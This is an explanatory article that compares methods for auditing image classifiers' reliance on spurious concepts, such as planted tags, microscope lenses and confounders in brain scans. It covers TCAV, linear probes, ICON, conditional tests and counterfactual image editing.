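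### The auditor who does not suspect the tag

TCAV failed on the cause-for-concern measure for all three cues. Its scores for wrists and finger joints did not differ significantly between networks that relied on a planted cue and networks that did not. This does not prove that the scores were the same, but an auditor could not have used them to tell which networks relied on a cue. TCAV scores each concept separately, so reliance on the tag does not necessarily lower the score for the wrist.

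Automatic concept discovery did not reliably solve this when Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of ACE, a method that cuts pictures into pieces and runs TCAV on the pieces. The segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. These are the median ratings from people who saw TCAV scores and from people who saw only the classifier's predictions.

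| | Normal network | Spurious network |
|---|---|---|
| Warned, with TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Warned, predictions only | 3 | 4 |
| Not warned, with TCAV | 4 | 3 |
| Not warned, predictions only | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the warned participants with TCAV rejected the spurious network, and that no method worked for participants without a warning. The first claim is true in the sense that the warned TCAV group's median rating of 2 is the only one below the midpoint. But participants with TCAV rated the spurious network one point below the normal one whether or not they were warned. The warning seems to have lowered their ratings of both networks, and the medians don't show that it helped them tell the two apart.

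Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute the wider conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They argue that existing ways of evaluating such methods have serious weaknesses, and that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Still, the limitation seems hard to avoid for TCAV as auditors normally use it, because someone has to supply the examples that define each concept.

### False alarms on normal networks

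The false-alarm measure is the relevant one for concepts a model never learned. Adebayo and colleagues report that TCAV did well on it, and that their tests indicate the normal networks did not rely on the cues.

The paper defines the measure as the similarity between a normal network's explanations and a spurious network's explanations, both on pictures with the cue, so higher similarity means more false alarms. For TCAV, the test found no significant difference, which would be a bad result under that definition. The paper treats it as a good result, so the test presumably compared something other than what the definition describes.

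Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to an output, clearly did worse. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. For dog breeds, the simplest gradient maps scored 0.71 on networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 on networks that did not, so anyone reading these maps would have concluded at least as often that the normal networks relied on the tag.

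An earlier study, *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021), found a much higher rate of false alarms for TCAV. It used negative controls, which are pairs of concept and class that should be unrelated. In a network trained on everyday photographs, it tested textures for the class "great white shark" and colours for the class "apron". Under the t-test that Kim and colleagues proposed, all of these concepts had significant TCAV scores, even after correction for multiple testing.

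Pfau and colleagues attribute the false positives to the t-test, which underestimates how much the scores of meaningless directions vary. They replaced it with a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels among the example pictures, computes a new direction from each shuffle, and counts how often the shuffled directions score at least as far from neutral as the real one. With this test, the false-positive rate fell to 5% for the aprons and 13% for the sharks. After the correction, it fell to zero for both.

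I would not lean heavily on either number.

Pfau and colleagues chose controls that seemed unrelated, but the network saw many colours and textures in training and may use some of them for these classes. The permutation test also can't remove contamination, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to both rulers and irregular moles. A ruler direction that is partly an irregular-mole direction can therefore still beat the shuffled ones. In the two-activation example, the test would give no false positives, but it would miss even A, because every shuffled direction also scores exactly 0 or 1.

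### A hundred concepts, most of them irrelevant

Rane and colleagues generate their own images, so they don't have to guess which concepts are irrelevant. Their simulator, ToyBrains, draws small images of coloured shapes using 16 attributes, such as a shape's position or brightness. For each image, it also produces a yes-or-no outcome, which represents a disease, and a table of 100 concepts, which represent facts such as a patient's sex or income.

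Only 15 of the 100 concepts affect the image. Two of these are confounders, which influence both the image and the outcome, as a patient's sex might. The other 13 change the image but have no bearing on the outcome. The remaining 85 have no effect on any pixel:

- 60 correlate with one of the 15 concepts that do affect the image, 20 each at r = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6;
- 22 are independent of everything else;
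- 3 influence the outcome but not the image.

Changing any of these 85 concepts does not change the image, so it cannot change anything inside the network. Their true importance is therefore zero by construction, a stronger guarantee than keeping a visible cue out of training.

For the other concepts, Rane and colleagues define true importance at a layer as

Var(E[H | do(z)]) / Var(H)

where H is the layer's activations, each rescaled to the same variance, and z is the concept. This is the share of the layer's variance that comes from setting z to its different values. It measures what a layer encodes, not what the network uses. Two layers before the output, the 13 concepts with no bearing on the outcome hold 72–84% of the true importance. At the output they hold 1–2%. The distinction does not matter for the 85 irrelevant concepts, whose importance is zero in either sense.

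Rane and colleagues trained 90 networks, covering six strengths of confounding, five network sizes and three random starts. They audited each with 500 images and 30 of the concepts. Besides probes and CAVs, they tested classical statistics, the simplest of which is marginal R². This is the share of variance in the activations that can be predicted from the concept, whereas a probe predicts the concept from the activations.

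As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concepts' importance scores rose 8–12-fold for the linear probe and 8–16-fold for marginal R². Marginal R² rises because an irrelevant concept connected to a layer only through its correlation r with a relevant one explains r² times as much variance as the relevant one does. At r = 0.2 its score is 4% of the relevant concept's, and at r = 0.6 it is 36%.

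The multiples look more alarming than they should because the chance baseline is close to zero. With 500 images, an unrelated concept explains about 0.2% of an activation's variance by chance, and sixteen times that is still only about 3%. The multiples also combine very different cases. A concept tied to a confounder gets 36% of the confounder's score, which is a lot if the confounder dominates the output but very little if it is a background shape. An auditor would be most likely to notice, and believe, the high scores that come from dominant confounders.

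The two types of CAV in the comparison, one from a trained classifier and one from the difference of means, had the same weakness. Rane and colleagues measured each method's total error as the distance between its importance shares and the true shares. In the two hidden layers they studied, confounders and correlated but irrelevant concepts accounted for 65–79% of every existing method's error. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that some of the error for probes and CAVs arises only because their scores aren't shares of variance.

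### A microscope the network never saw

The same group ran a test on real skin photographs. They removed the 795 pictures in ISIC 2019 that contained a microscope lens and trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on most of the rest, so this clean network had never seen a lens on skin. They then inserted an artificial lens into some of the auditing dataset's pictures, all of them melanomas. They made nine versions of this dataset, raising the share of melanomas with a lens from 10% to 90% and the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94.

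The network stayed the same throughout, and the score for the lens should have stayed near zero in the network's last two layers. This expectation need not apply to early layers, because any visible object affects them.

Although the network had never learned to use the lens, the linear probe's score for it rose with the correlation and reached 12% of the total across 18 items (nine artifacts and nine diagnoses). An even split would give each item about 5.6%, roughly half as much.

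A hypothetical probe that can recognise only melanoma shows how this happens. When 10% of melanomas have a lens, the probe does best by always answering "no lens", and its kappa is 0. When 90% do, it can answer "lens" for every melanoma. It then catches every lens, and nine out of ten of its "lens" answers are right, without any information about lenses.

The CAV scores, by contrast, were high even at the lowest correlation, and they rose and fell as the correlation increased. The cause is probably TCAV's sign-counting, which can give a high score to a concept the model ignores even when the correlation is weak. An auditor who expects false positives only from strong correlations would be safer with a probe than with TCAV.

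Rane and colleagues also tested a concept that was correlated with another artifact instead of with the diagnosis. They used a network that relied on the lens to some extent, because 40% of the melanomas in its training pictures had one. They then added a timestamp, which no network had seen in training, to a growing share of the auditing pictures that had a lens. This raised the correlation between timestamp and lens from 0.32 to 0.95.

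The probe's score for the timestamp again followed the correlation. The difference-of-means CAV gave it about 9% throughout, while the trained CAV's score ranged from 0.5% to 11% across auditing datasets. ICON, the alternative Rane and colleagues propose, scores all the concepts jointly. Its score for the timestamp stayed below 1% in both tests.

The exact numbers may not be reliable, since each comes from one network and one set of 2,459 test pictures, with no significance tests. Rane and colleagues also treat the true importance as zero because the cue was absent from training. But VGG-16 had already learned from ImageNet's everyday photographs, so it might respond to a lens or printed digits anyway. Pasting the lens into ordinary pictures and counting the changed diagnoses, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their tags, would show whether the network responds to the lens.

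But a hidden response to the lens could not explain the main result. The network's parameters were frozen, so it responded to a given picture the same way in all nine audits. Only the frequency of the lens changed between audits, yet the probe's score rose.

Balancing the examples partly solves this problem too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends training the CAV for a suspected shortcut on pictures from a single class. This should help with the lens, since melanomas with and without a lens differ in little else. It would not be enough for the timestamp, because every picture with a timestamp also had a lens, while many melanomas without a timestamp had no lens. The timestamp direction would therefore still be partly a lens direction.

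### The model's share of the score

In the formula for marginal R², the variance that the relevant concept explains depends largely on the network, while r² is a separate factor that depends only on the auditing dataset. A probe's score also depends on both the network and the dataset, but their effects are harder to separate. TCAV combines the network's gradient with a direction derived from the examples. If the network never learned a concept, a high score for that concept comes almost entirely from the data.

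The reverse experiment keeps the auditing pictures fixed and changes the network, to show how much of a score comes from the network. Rane and colleagues trained ten networks with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanomas, and audited all of them on the same pictures. The lens improved the networks' accuracy by between 0.2 and 7.0 percentage points. Part of that range comes from how often the lens appears, because a lens in only 10% of melanomas can't raise accuracy much, however strongly the network relies on it.

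Probes and CAVs showed only subtle and inconsistent differences between the clean network and the one trained with the lens in 40% of melanomas. Before Rane and colleagues converted the scores to shares, those from the probe and the difference-of-means CAV did rise with the training rate, but mostly between 0% and 10%. So the scores do contain information about the network, but they seem to indicate whether it has learned something about the lens more than how much it relies on it.

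Including the gradient can make a large difference when the network uses a concept strongly. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* with OpenFlamingo-4B, a model that takes pictures and text and produces text. They fine-tuned 60 copies on simple shapes so that one feature, such as redness, counted strongly against a label (a correlation of −0.8). They reversed this relationship in the auditing pictures, so that the feature went with the label.

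Their own score averages the derivatives along a CAV, taking into account their sizes as well as their signs. It gave the correct, negative sign for 92% of the models, while a score based only on how the feature and the model's output varied together was correct for 18%. This result fits the earlier algebra, because r + c is negative whenever the model's negative weight c is larger in size than the correlation r included in the direction. But all 60 models had learned to use the feature, so the experiment does not show that the score would be near zero for a feature that a model ignores.

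An auditor with a single network and no planted cues can run part of the lens experiment by recomputing the score on a subset of the pictures in which the concept and the diagnosis are less correlated. If the score falls by more than sampling noise would explain, the drop came from the data, because the network has not changed. ISIC 2019 has so few ruler pictures that the noise could be large. A stable score doesn't prove that the network relies on the concept, since the timestamp's score from the difference-of-means CAV stayed at 9% at every correlation Rane and colleagues tried.

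## Can a correlational score be corrected by accounting for the other concepts?

Probes and CAVs assess one concept at a time, so a concept's score can also reflect whatever tends to accompany it. The usual remedy in statistics is to include the other variables in the same regression. For a classifier, that means regressing a layer's activations on all the annotated concepts at once. This removes most of the false positives that the lens and the timestamp produced, but it can also reduce the measured importance of concepts the network uses, and it sometimes assigns importance to a concept that had none before.

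### Omitted-variable bias

Suppose an outcome depends on two variables:

Y = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + noise

An analyst who leaves out X₂ and regresses Y on X₁ alone will not recover β₁. With enough data, the slope comes out as

β₁ + β₂ · Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

The second term is omitted-variable bias. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the formula in this form. The bias is zero only if X₂ has no effect on Y or does not correlate with X₁.

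In the two-activation example, h₁ was A plus noise and did not depend on B. Regressing h₁ on B alone gives a slope of r, so 0.6 at r = 0.6, and a larger auditing dataset makes this estimate more precise without moving it toward the correct value of 0. Regressing h₁ on both A and B gives a slope of 1 for A and 0 for B at any correlation below 1. However, the correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated slope by 1/(1 − r²), which is 1.6 at r = 0.6 and about 10 at r = 0.95.

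Networks can pick up the same bias during training. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, consider an outcome that depends on an image X and, separately, on a covariate Z such as the patient's sex. If the two effects add up, the best prediction from the image alone is

f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X]

where f_X and f_Z are the two effects. The network absorbs as much of Z's effect as it can infer from the image. In their example, alcohol misuse correlates with sex for social reasons, so a network that can infer sex from a brain scan will give any male-looking brain a higher risk. That is real reliance, and an audit should find it without adding an omitted-variable bias of its own.

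### How ICON divides up a layer

Rane and colleagues designed ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) for this purpose. It works as follows.

1. Make a table C with one row per picture and one column per concept, and add the true outcome as a last column. Make a second table H of the layer's activations for the same pictures. Rescale every column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Find a weighted mix of the concepts, Cv, and a weighted mix of the activations, Hu, that have the largest possible covariance, keeping u and v at length 1. This technique, partial least squares, suits tables with many correlated columns.
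3. Subtract from each table whatever its own mix accounts for, and look for the next pair of mixes in what remains. Stop when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
4. For each activation mix, rank the columns of C by their squared weights in v. Add them to a regression in that order, and credit each with the *additional* variance it explains.
5. Convert these credits into shares of the layer's variance and add them up over all the mixes.

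As a formula, the importance of concept k is

Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² · ΔSSᵢₖ / Var(H)

where ΔSSᵢₖ is the additional variance that concept k explains in activation mix i, and γᵢ lists the coefficients that rebuild the layer's activations from that mix. The importances and the unexplained share add up to 1.

The outcome column is a proxy for signs of disease that nobody has annotated. Credit is also split between this column and the concepts, so a concept that merely correlates with the diagnosis should get little.

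Step 4 uses sequential sums of squares, which assign any variance that two concepts share to whichever enters first. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not determine how to divide shared variance. They assign it to the strongest contributor to reduce false positives.

At a hidden layer, ICON still measures what the layer encodes. The ICON paper therefore recommends following each concept's share from layer to layer up to the logits, where the score describes the output itself.

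### Accuracy where the answer is known

In the ToyBrains simulation, an error of 0 means a method's importance shares match the true ones, and an error of 1 means they disagree completely. These are the median errors over the 90 networks.

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

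Partial R² is the explained variance that a full regression loses when the analyst removes one concept. This ordinary regression measure did as well as ICON at the output. ICON was clearly better in the hidden layers, though with an error of 0.34 it still assigned about a third of the importance to the wrong concepts.

ICON's scores for irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of at most 1.2 as those concepts' correlation with relevant ones rose from 0 to 0.6. Partial R² was similarly stable, but even at zero correlation it gave irrelevant concepts several times as much importance as ICON did. Overfitting probably explains these higher scores, since the regression had 31 columns and only 500 images. With about 5,000 images, partial R² matched ICON's error in the layer before the output. Much of ICON's advantage therefore seems to come from needing less data. This matters in medicine, where an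 auditor may have a few hundred annotated cases.

On the skin photographs, ICON kept the scores for the never-seen lens and timestamp below 1%, and its scores rose when networks did rely on a concept. Across the ten networks trained with the lens in 0% to 90% of melanomas, the lens's score at the output rose from about 0% to 43%.

Those percentages are shares of the variance that the nine artifacts and nine diagnoses together explain, not of all the variance. The 18 items left about 55% of the output's variance unexplained in the clean network and 42% in the network with a lens in 40% of its melanomas. In every hidden layer, they left roughly 80% or more unexplained. The differences between layers are still informative. Both networks encoded the lens in their early layers, but in the clean network this encoding had faded by the fourth layer before the output.

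### Two audits of brain scans

Rane and colleagues also audited two networks that nobody had deliberately made to rely on particular concepts. They used 30 annotated concepts and scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

The first network distinguished weekly binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed about 40% of the output's variance to sex, more than to any other concept. Once sex was in the regression, ICON attributed almost none of the variance to binge drinking itself. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, along with binge drinking, body mass index and a history of addiction.

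When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking did not correlate, accuracy fell to 53.3%, eliminating two-thirds of the margin over chance. In the original sample, sex and binge drinking had a correlation of 0.23 and each split the sample roughly in half, so guessing from sex alone would be right about 61.5% of the time. The original network did no better. ICON's diagnosis therefore looks right, although the remaining 3.3 points above chance could reflect a weak genuine signal, and the retrained network may not work the same way as the original.

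The second network estimated age from scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age, left about 22% unexplained and gave everything else less than 1%. The probe scored many other concepts highly, led by employment status and sex. To check which method was right, Rane and colleagues took each method's top five concepts after age, eight distinct concepts in total, and ran two tests.

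- **Change in error.** They compared people chosen so that the concept no longer correlated with age to a matched group in which it still did. A network that used the concept as a stand-in for age should make larger errors on the first group.
- **Conditional dependence.** They predicted the network's output from age and the other seven concepts, predicted the concept from the same variables, and checked whether the two sets of prediction errors correlated.

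| Concept | Probe score (rank) | ICON share (rank) | Conditional dependence, χ² (largest P) | Change in error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment status | 0.360 (1) | 0.000 | 6.41 (0.15) | not feasible |
| Sex | 0.108 (2) | 0.000 | 2.40 (0.44) | −0.002 |
| Reaction time | 0.082 (3) | 0.001 (2) | 19.15 (<0.001)* | +0.010 |
| Income | 0.072 (4) | 0.000 | 8.06 (0.011) | +0.024 |
| Blood pressure | 0.072 (5) | 0.001 (5) | 10.89 (0.0065) | +0.038 |
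| Alcohol frequency | 0.007 | 0.001 (3) | 28.99 (<0.001)* | −0.031 |
| Scan date | 0.001 | 0.004 (1) | 89.30 (<0.001)* | not feasible |
| Position of scanner table | 0.000 | 0.001 (4) | 1.87 (0.48) | −0.069 |

None of the changes in error was significant, and all were under a month. The three concepts with significant conditional dependence (marked with an asterisk) are the three that ICON ranked highest. Blood pressure only narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.0063, so the match is slightly less clear-cut than it looks.

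Like ICON, the conditional test holds age fixed, so both could miss a concept that the network uses as a stand-in for age. The error test is better evidence on that point, but it wasn't feasible for employment status, the probe's top concept. For example, the youngest group had no retired people to sample. But the probe's high scores for sex and income look like false positives.

### When the network uses both concepts

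The 15 concepts that affect the ToyBrains images are independent of one another, so the simulation never includes a network that uses two correlated concepts. A small calculation shows what ICON does in that case.

Suppose an activation equals 0.6c₁ + 0.4c₂, where both concepts have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Raising c₁ by one unit with c₂ fixed raises the activation by 0.6, and doing the same with c₂ raises it by 0.4. The activation's variance is

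0.6² + 0.4² + 2 · 0.6 · 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.904

Its covariance is 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.92 with c₁ and 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.88 with c₂, so ICON enters c₁ first. The shares are then

c₁: 0.92² / 0.904 = 93.6%

c₂: 0.4² · (1 − 0.8²) / 0.904 = 6.4%

The second concept has two-thirds of the first one's effect but about a fifteenth of its score, so an auditor could easily dismiss it as noise. If their effects were equal, the scores would still split 90% to 10%, and sampling noise would determine which concept got the 90%.

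The score for c₂ also depends on how correlated the concepts are in the auditing dataset. For the same activation, the score is 30.8% if the concepts are uncorrelated, 21.9% at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.6% at 0.95. Correlation in the auditing dataset therefore lowers ICON's score for a secondary concept the network uses, whereas it raises a probe's score for a concept the network ignores.

The outcome column can lower the score of a concept that the network uses in the same way. Let c₁ be the diagnosis, which the network recognises from the mole, and let c₂ be the lens. If the lens and the diagnosis had a correlation of 0.8 in the auditing dataset, a network that gives the lens 40% of the weight would get a lens score of 6.4%. In both of ICON's successful detections, the concept's correlation with the outcome was low, at 0.30 for the lens and 0.23 for sex. In the skin tests, Rane and colleagues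 raised the correlation only for cues that the network had never learned, so a shortcut that is both used and strongly correlated with the diagnosis remains untested.

Other rules for dividing variance make different errors. The last column of this table shows the score each rule would give c₂ if the activation equaled c₁, so the correct score would be zero.

| Rule | c₁ (weight 0.6) | c₂ (weight 0.4) | c₂ if ignored |
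|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone (marginal R²) | 93.6% | 85.7% | 64% |
| Unique contribution only (partial R²) | 14.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Average over both orders (Shapley R²) | 54.0% | 46.0% | 32% |
| Strongest first (ICON) | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
| In proportion to unique contributions | 69.2% | 30.8% | 0% |

The Shapley rule treats used concepts more evenly, but it gives an ignored concept a third of the credit. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) notes that statisticians have long known about this flaw. The proportional rule, which *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) develops for correlated inputs, does best here because it gives nothing to an ignored concept and a substantial share to a secondary one. But it divides the credit according to the concepts' unique contributions, which are small and hard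 to estimate when concepts are strongly correlated. Nobody seems to have tried it on concept scores.

Although the division of variance is arbitrary, a regression with both concepts and enough pictures would recover the slopes, 0.6 and 0.4. An auditor who cares about secondary reliance should therefore look at the slopes at the output as well as the shares, although slopes become unstable in small samples.

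### Missing concepts and non-linear encoding

Controlling for other concepts works only for concepts the auditor has labeled. If the auditor of the two-activation network has labels for B but not for A, ICON attributes 33% of the variance of h₁ to B (with r = 0.6 and σ² = 0.1), although h₁ does not depend on B. The auditor can tell from the unexplained 67% that something is missing, but not that the 33% attributed to B is false.

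The unexplained share also includes anything the layer encodes non-linearly. The classifier from earlier outputs "melanoma" when a picture has a ruler or a dark border but not both. If the two features are independent and each appears in half the pictures, neither correlates with the output, so ICON gives both a score of zero and reports all of the output's variance as unexplained. Rane and colleagues say they cannot yet separate missing concepts from non-linear encoding. About half of the output's variance is unexplained in the skin networks, so a low score there is weak evidence that a network ignores a concept.

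### How controlling can create importance

Adding variables to a regression can also introduce errors. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a blood test for diabetes. A patient's glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the patient's breakfast and Y is 1 for a diabetic and 0 otherwise. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. But among patients with a reading of 125, a light breakfast makes diabetes much more likely, because the food cannot explain the high reading. With their numbers, the probability is roughly 95% if C is 20 and below 5% if C is 60. The reading is a *collider*, a common effect of two causes, and holding a collider fixed links its causes. Ordinary Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, therefore make a big breakfast look protective.

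That importance may correctly describe a model, even though it is false as a claim about diabetes. A good classifier with access to both numbers would correct the reading for breakfast, so its output would depend on C. Martin and Haufe want to know which variables are relevant to the disease, not which ones a model relies on.

In an audit, the auditor's own regression can assign importance to a concept the classifier doesn't use. Suppose a classifier's output equals M, the visible irregularity of a mole, and the diagnosis is M + S + noise, where S is family history, which no photograph shows. All three terms are independent with variance 1. S does not correlate with the output, so a regression on S alone correctly gives it zero. If ICON is given both S and the diagnosis, the diagnosis enters first and gets 33%. S then gets 17%, because knowing the family history helps to work out M from the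 diagnosis.

Adding a column for M would solve this, but the outcome column is included because features like M often lack labels. Dropping the outcome column would also solve it, but would bring back false positives for concepts that merely correlate with the diagnosis. The ToyBrains simulation includes three concepts that, like S, affect only the outcome. ICON still had the lowest total error in the hidden layers, so the effect was presumably modest there.

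Martin and Haufe solve the collider problem by intervening on the other variables instead of conditioning on their observed values. The importance of X given a set of variables S becomes

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Setting the glucose reading by intervention cuts its link to breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. But calculating this from data requires knowing which variables cause which. The method also requires each variable to mean the same thing in every example, which is true of a glucose reading but not of a pixel. Martin and Haufe therefore do not consider images.

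### Tests and uncertainty estimates

Instead of dividing variance, an auditor can also test whether a concept carries information about the output that the other concepts lack. Teneggi and Sulam (2024) turn this test into a betting game in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*. Each step compares the concept's real value for a picture with a substitute drawn from the values that are plausible given the other concepts. If the output depends on the concept beyond what the others convey, bets on telling the real value from the substitute tend to win. The test starts with a stake of 1 and counts the concept as important when the stake reaches 20, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%. Concepts that reach 20 sooner rank higher.

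In the 0.6 and 0.4 example, a test of this kind would eventually detect c₂, because c₂ has an effect that c₁ cannot account for, but it would not measure how much c₂ matters. The 5% guarantee limits how often the test wrongly finds that a concept carries information about the output beyond what the other listed concepts provide. It does not limit how often a concept that the classifier ignores is detected. If irregular moles are missing from the list, the ruler does carry such information, and the test will correctly detect it even if the classifier ignores rulers. The guarantee also requires realistic substitutes, which Teneggi and Sulam have to estimate from data except in their simulations.

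They tried the method on photographs of animals, testing ten attributes that each species often has and ten that it lacks. The conditional test agreed with these labels somewhat less well than a test of each concept alone (F1 scores of 0.57 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect). But the labels record what the animals look like, not what the classifier uses, so this comparison can't show which test measures reliance better.

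*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) focuses on noise in the concept measurements. Its method, U-ACE, regresses a classifier's logits on concept scores from CLIP and shrinks the weight of any concept that it cannot measure reliably from the classifier's own activations. In the paper's example, the output depends on one direction in the network, and the only two concepts on the list overlap with that direction by 2% and 1%. Ordinary regression can reconstruct the output from the tiny difference between these nearly irrelevant concepts, so it gives them weights of 99 and −98. U-ACE keeps both weights close to zero.

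U-ACE also did better with long lists of candidate words. Piratla and colleagues tested it on an ImageNet classifier with 2,020 candidate words, using 40 classes with a known incidental feature, such as a door in pictures of doormats. That feature appeared among U-ACE's top ten words for 25 classes, compared with 22 and 14 for two bottleneck methods. Shrinkage can still hide a classifier's reliance on a secondary concept. If c₂ in the earlier example is hard to recognise, a strong enough penalty reduces its weight to zero and raises the weight of c₁ from 0.6 to 0.92.

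U-ACE reduces the influence of the auditing dataset but does not remove it. Piratla and colleagues audited one scene classifier with two collections of pictures. Between the two audits, a concept's rank moved by an average of 19% of the list's length under U-ACE, compared with 41% under TCAV.

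## How can a concept in an image be changed, and what can go wrong?

An auditor who edits the image itself doesn't need labels for the other concepts, because whatever the edit leaves alone stays the same, labelled or not. Goyal and colleagues explain the causal concept effect with an example. Suppose cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in the training photographs, but the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Editing the cars out of the bicycle photographs would hardly change the output for "bicycle", but many correlational scores would still give "car" as an explanation.

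The hard part is editing out the cars, because any mistakes in the editing end up in the score.

### Exact effects and estimates

An auditor who controls the program that makes the pictures can measure the effect exactly by changing one setting, remaking each picture and averaging the differences in the classifier's output. For ordinary photographs, Goyal and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) instead. A VAE's encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers, and its decoder turns such a list back into a picture. In the conditional version, the decoder also takes the class and the concept as inputs, which allows two estimates of the effect.

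- The decoder-only estimate starts from a random list of numbers. The decoder draws a picture from it twice, with and without the concept, and the auditor averages the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two drawings.
- The encoder–decoder estimate starts from a real picture. The encoder compresses it, the decoder redraws it with the concept reversed, and the auditor compares the classifier's outputs for the original and the redrawing.

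Goyal and colleagues checked both against exact effects. In their BARS dataset, each picture contains one bar, the classifier decides whether it is horizontal or vertical, and the concept is the bar's colour, red or green. In COCO-Miniplaces, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. They chose these two classes because networks confuse them, and with classes that were easy to tell apart, the network ignored the object.

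The percentages below show how often the concept appeared in each class. The observed difference, as before, involves no editing.

| Dataset | Concept in each class | Exact effect | Decoder only | Encoder–decoder | Observed difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARS | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| BARS | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BARS | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
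| BARS | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| COCO-Miniplaces | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| COCO-Miniplaces | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| COCO-Miniplaces | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| COCO-Miniplaces | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The first row is a false positive for both correlational measures. If the two orientations are equally common, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so any accurate classifier would show an observed difference of about 0.20. In another version, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. The network still learned to ignore the colour, but the TCAV score was 1.0.

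All the other rows show partial reliance. The observed difference exceeds the exact effect by 0.10 to 0.50, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it. TCAV scores are on a different scale, but on COCO-Miniplaces they rise only from 0.94 to 1.00 while the exact effect roughly doubles, from 0.33 to 0.69.

The decoder-only estimate was within about 0.06 of the exact effect every time. The encoder–decoder estimate was often around half the exact effect, and in one case it was 0.04 instead of 0.39. One likely reason is that the numbers the encoder infers from a red bar retain some of the redness, which the decoder then puts back. Comparing a real picture with a redrawn one also mixes the effect of the concept with the effect of redrawing.

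Goyal and colleagues then tested coloured handwritten digits, varying how strongly each digit was associated with one colour. Their score for this dataset averages the change over ten outputs, so it cannot exceed 0.2. As the association weakened, the exact effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058 and the observed difference fell from 0.154 to 0.118. Both estimates stayed within 0.005 of the exact effect.

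The evidence from real faces is weaker because there is no exact effect to compare the estimates with. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers to tell men from women in celebrity portraits from CelebA, and used StarGAN, another generator, to change people's hair colour. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blonde, StarGAN gave an effect of 0.52 and the two VAE estimates were 0.59 and 0.51. The observed difference was 0.75. The generators' estimates are fairly close, but both generators could make the same mistake, such as adding makeup along with blonde hair.

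They also propose two checks on a generator. Changing the class label should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have none. On the coloured digits, the effects were 0.152 and 0.003. A generator that fails either check is unreliable, but one that passes both may still be unreliable, because neither check involves two correlated concepts, which a generator is most likely to confuse.

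### What has replaced these generators

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid shift from VAEs and similar generators to diffusion and flow-matching models. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step. Many auditors now give written instructions to a general-purpose image editor instead of training a generator.

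The new pictures look much better, but the edits are not always more successful. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) attaches a small trainable network to a frozen diffusion model and compares the result with older generators on CelebA. (GANs, like StarGAN, learn by trying to fool a network that detects fakes.)

| | VAE | GAN | Causal-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real pictures (FID, lower is better) | 59.4 | 27.9 | 8.2 |
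| Difference from the original when nothing should change (LPIPS, lower is better) | 0.282 | 0.276 | 0.017 |
| Success of gender edits (F1, out of 100) | 90.9 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| Success of beard edits (F1, out of 100) | 29.6 | 23.3 | 52.1 |
| Unintended change (CLD, lower is better) | 0.299 | 0.304 | 0.310 |

Realism improved about sevenfold over the VAE, but beard edits still often failed, and the measure of unintended change got slightly worse. An auditor who judged a generator by how realistic its images look would miss both problems. If an edit fails to add a beard, a classifier that relies on beards will seem to ignore them.

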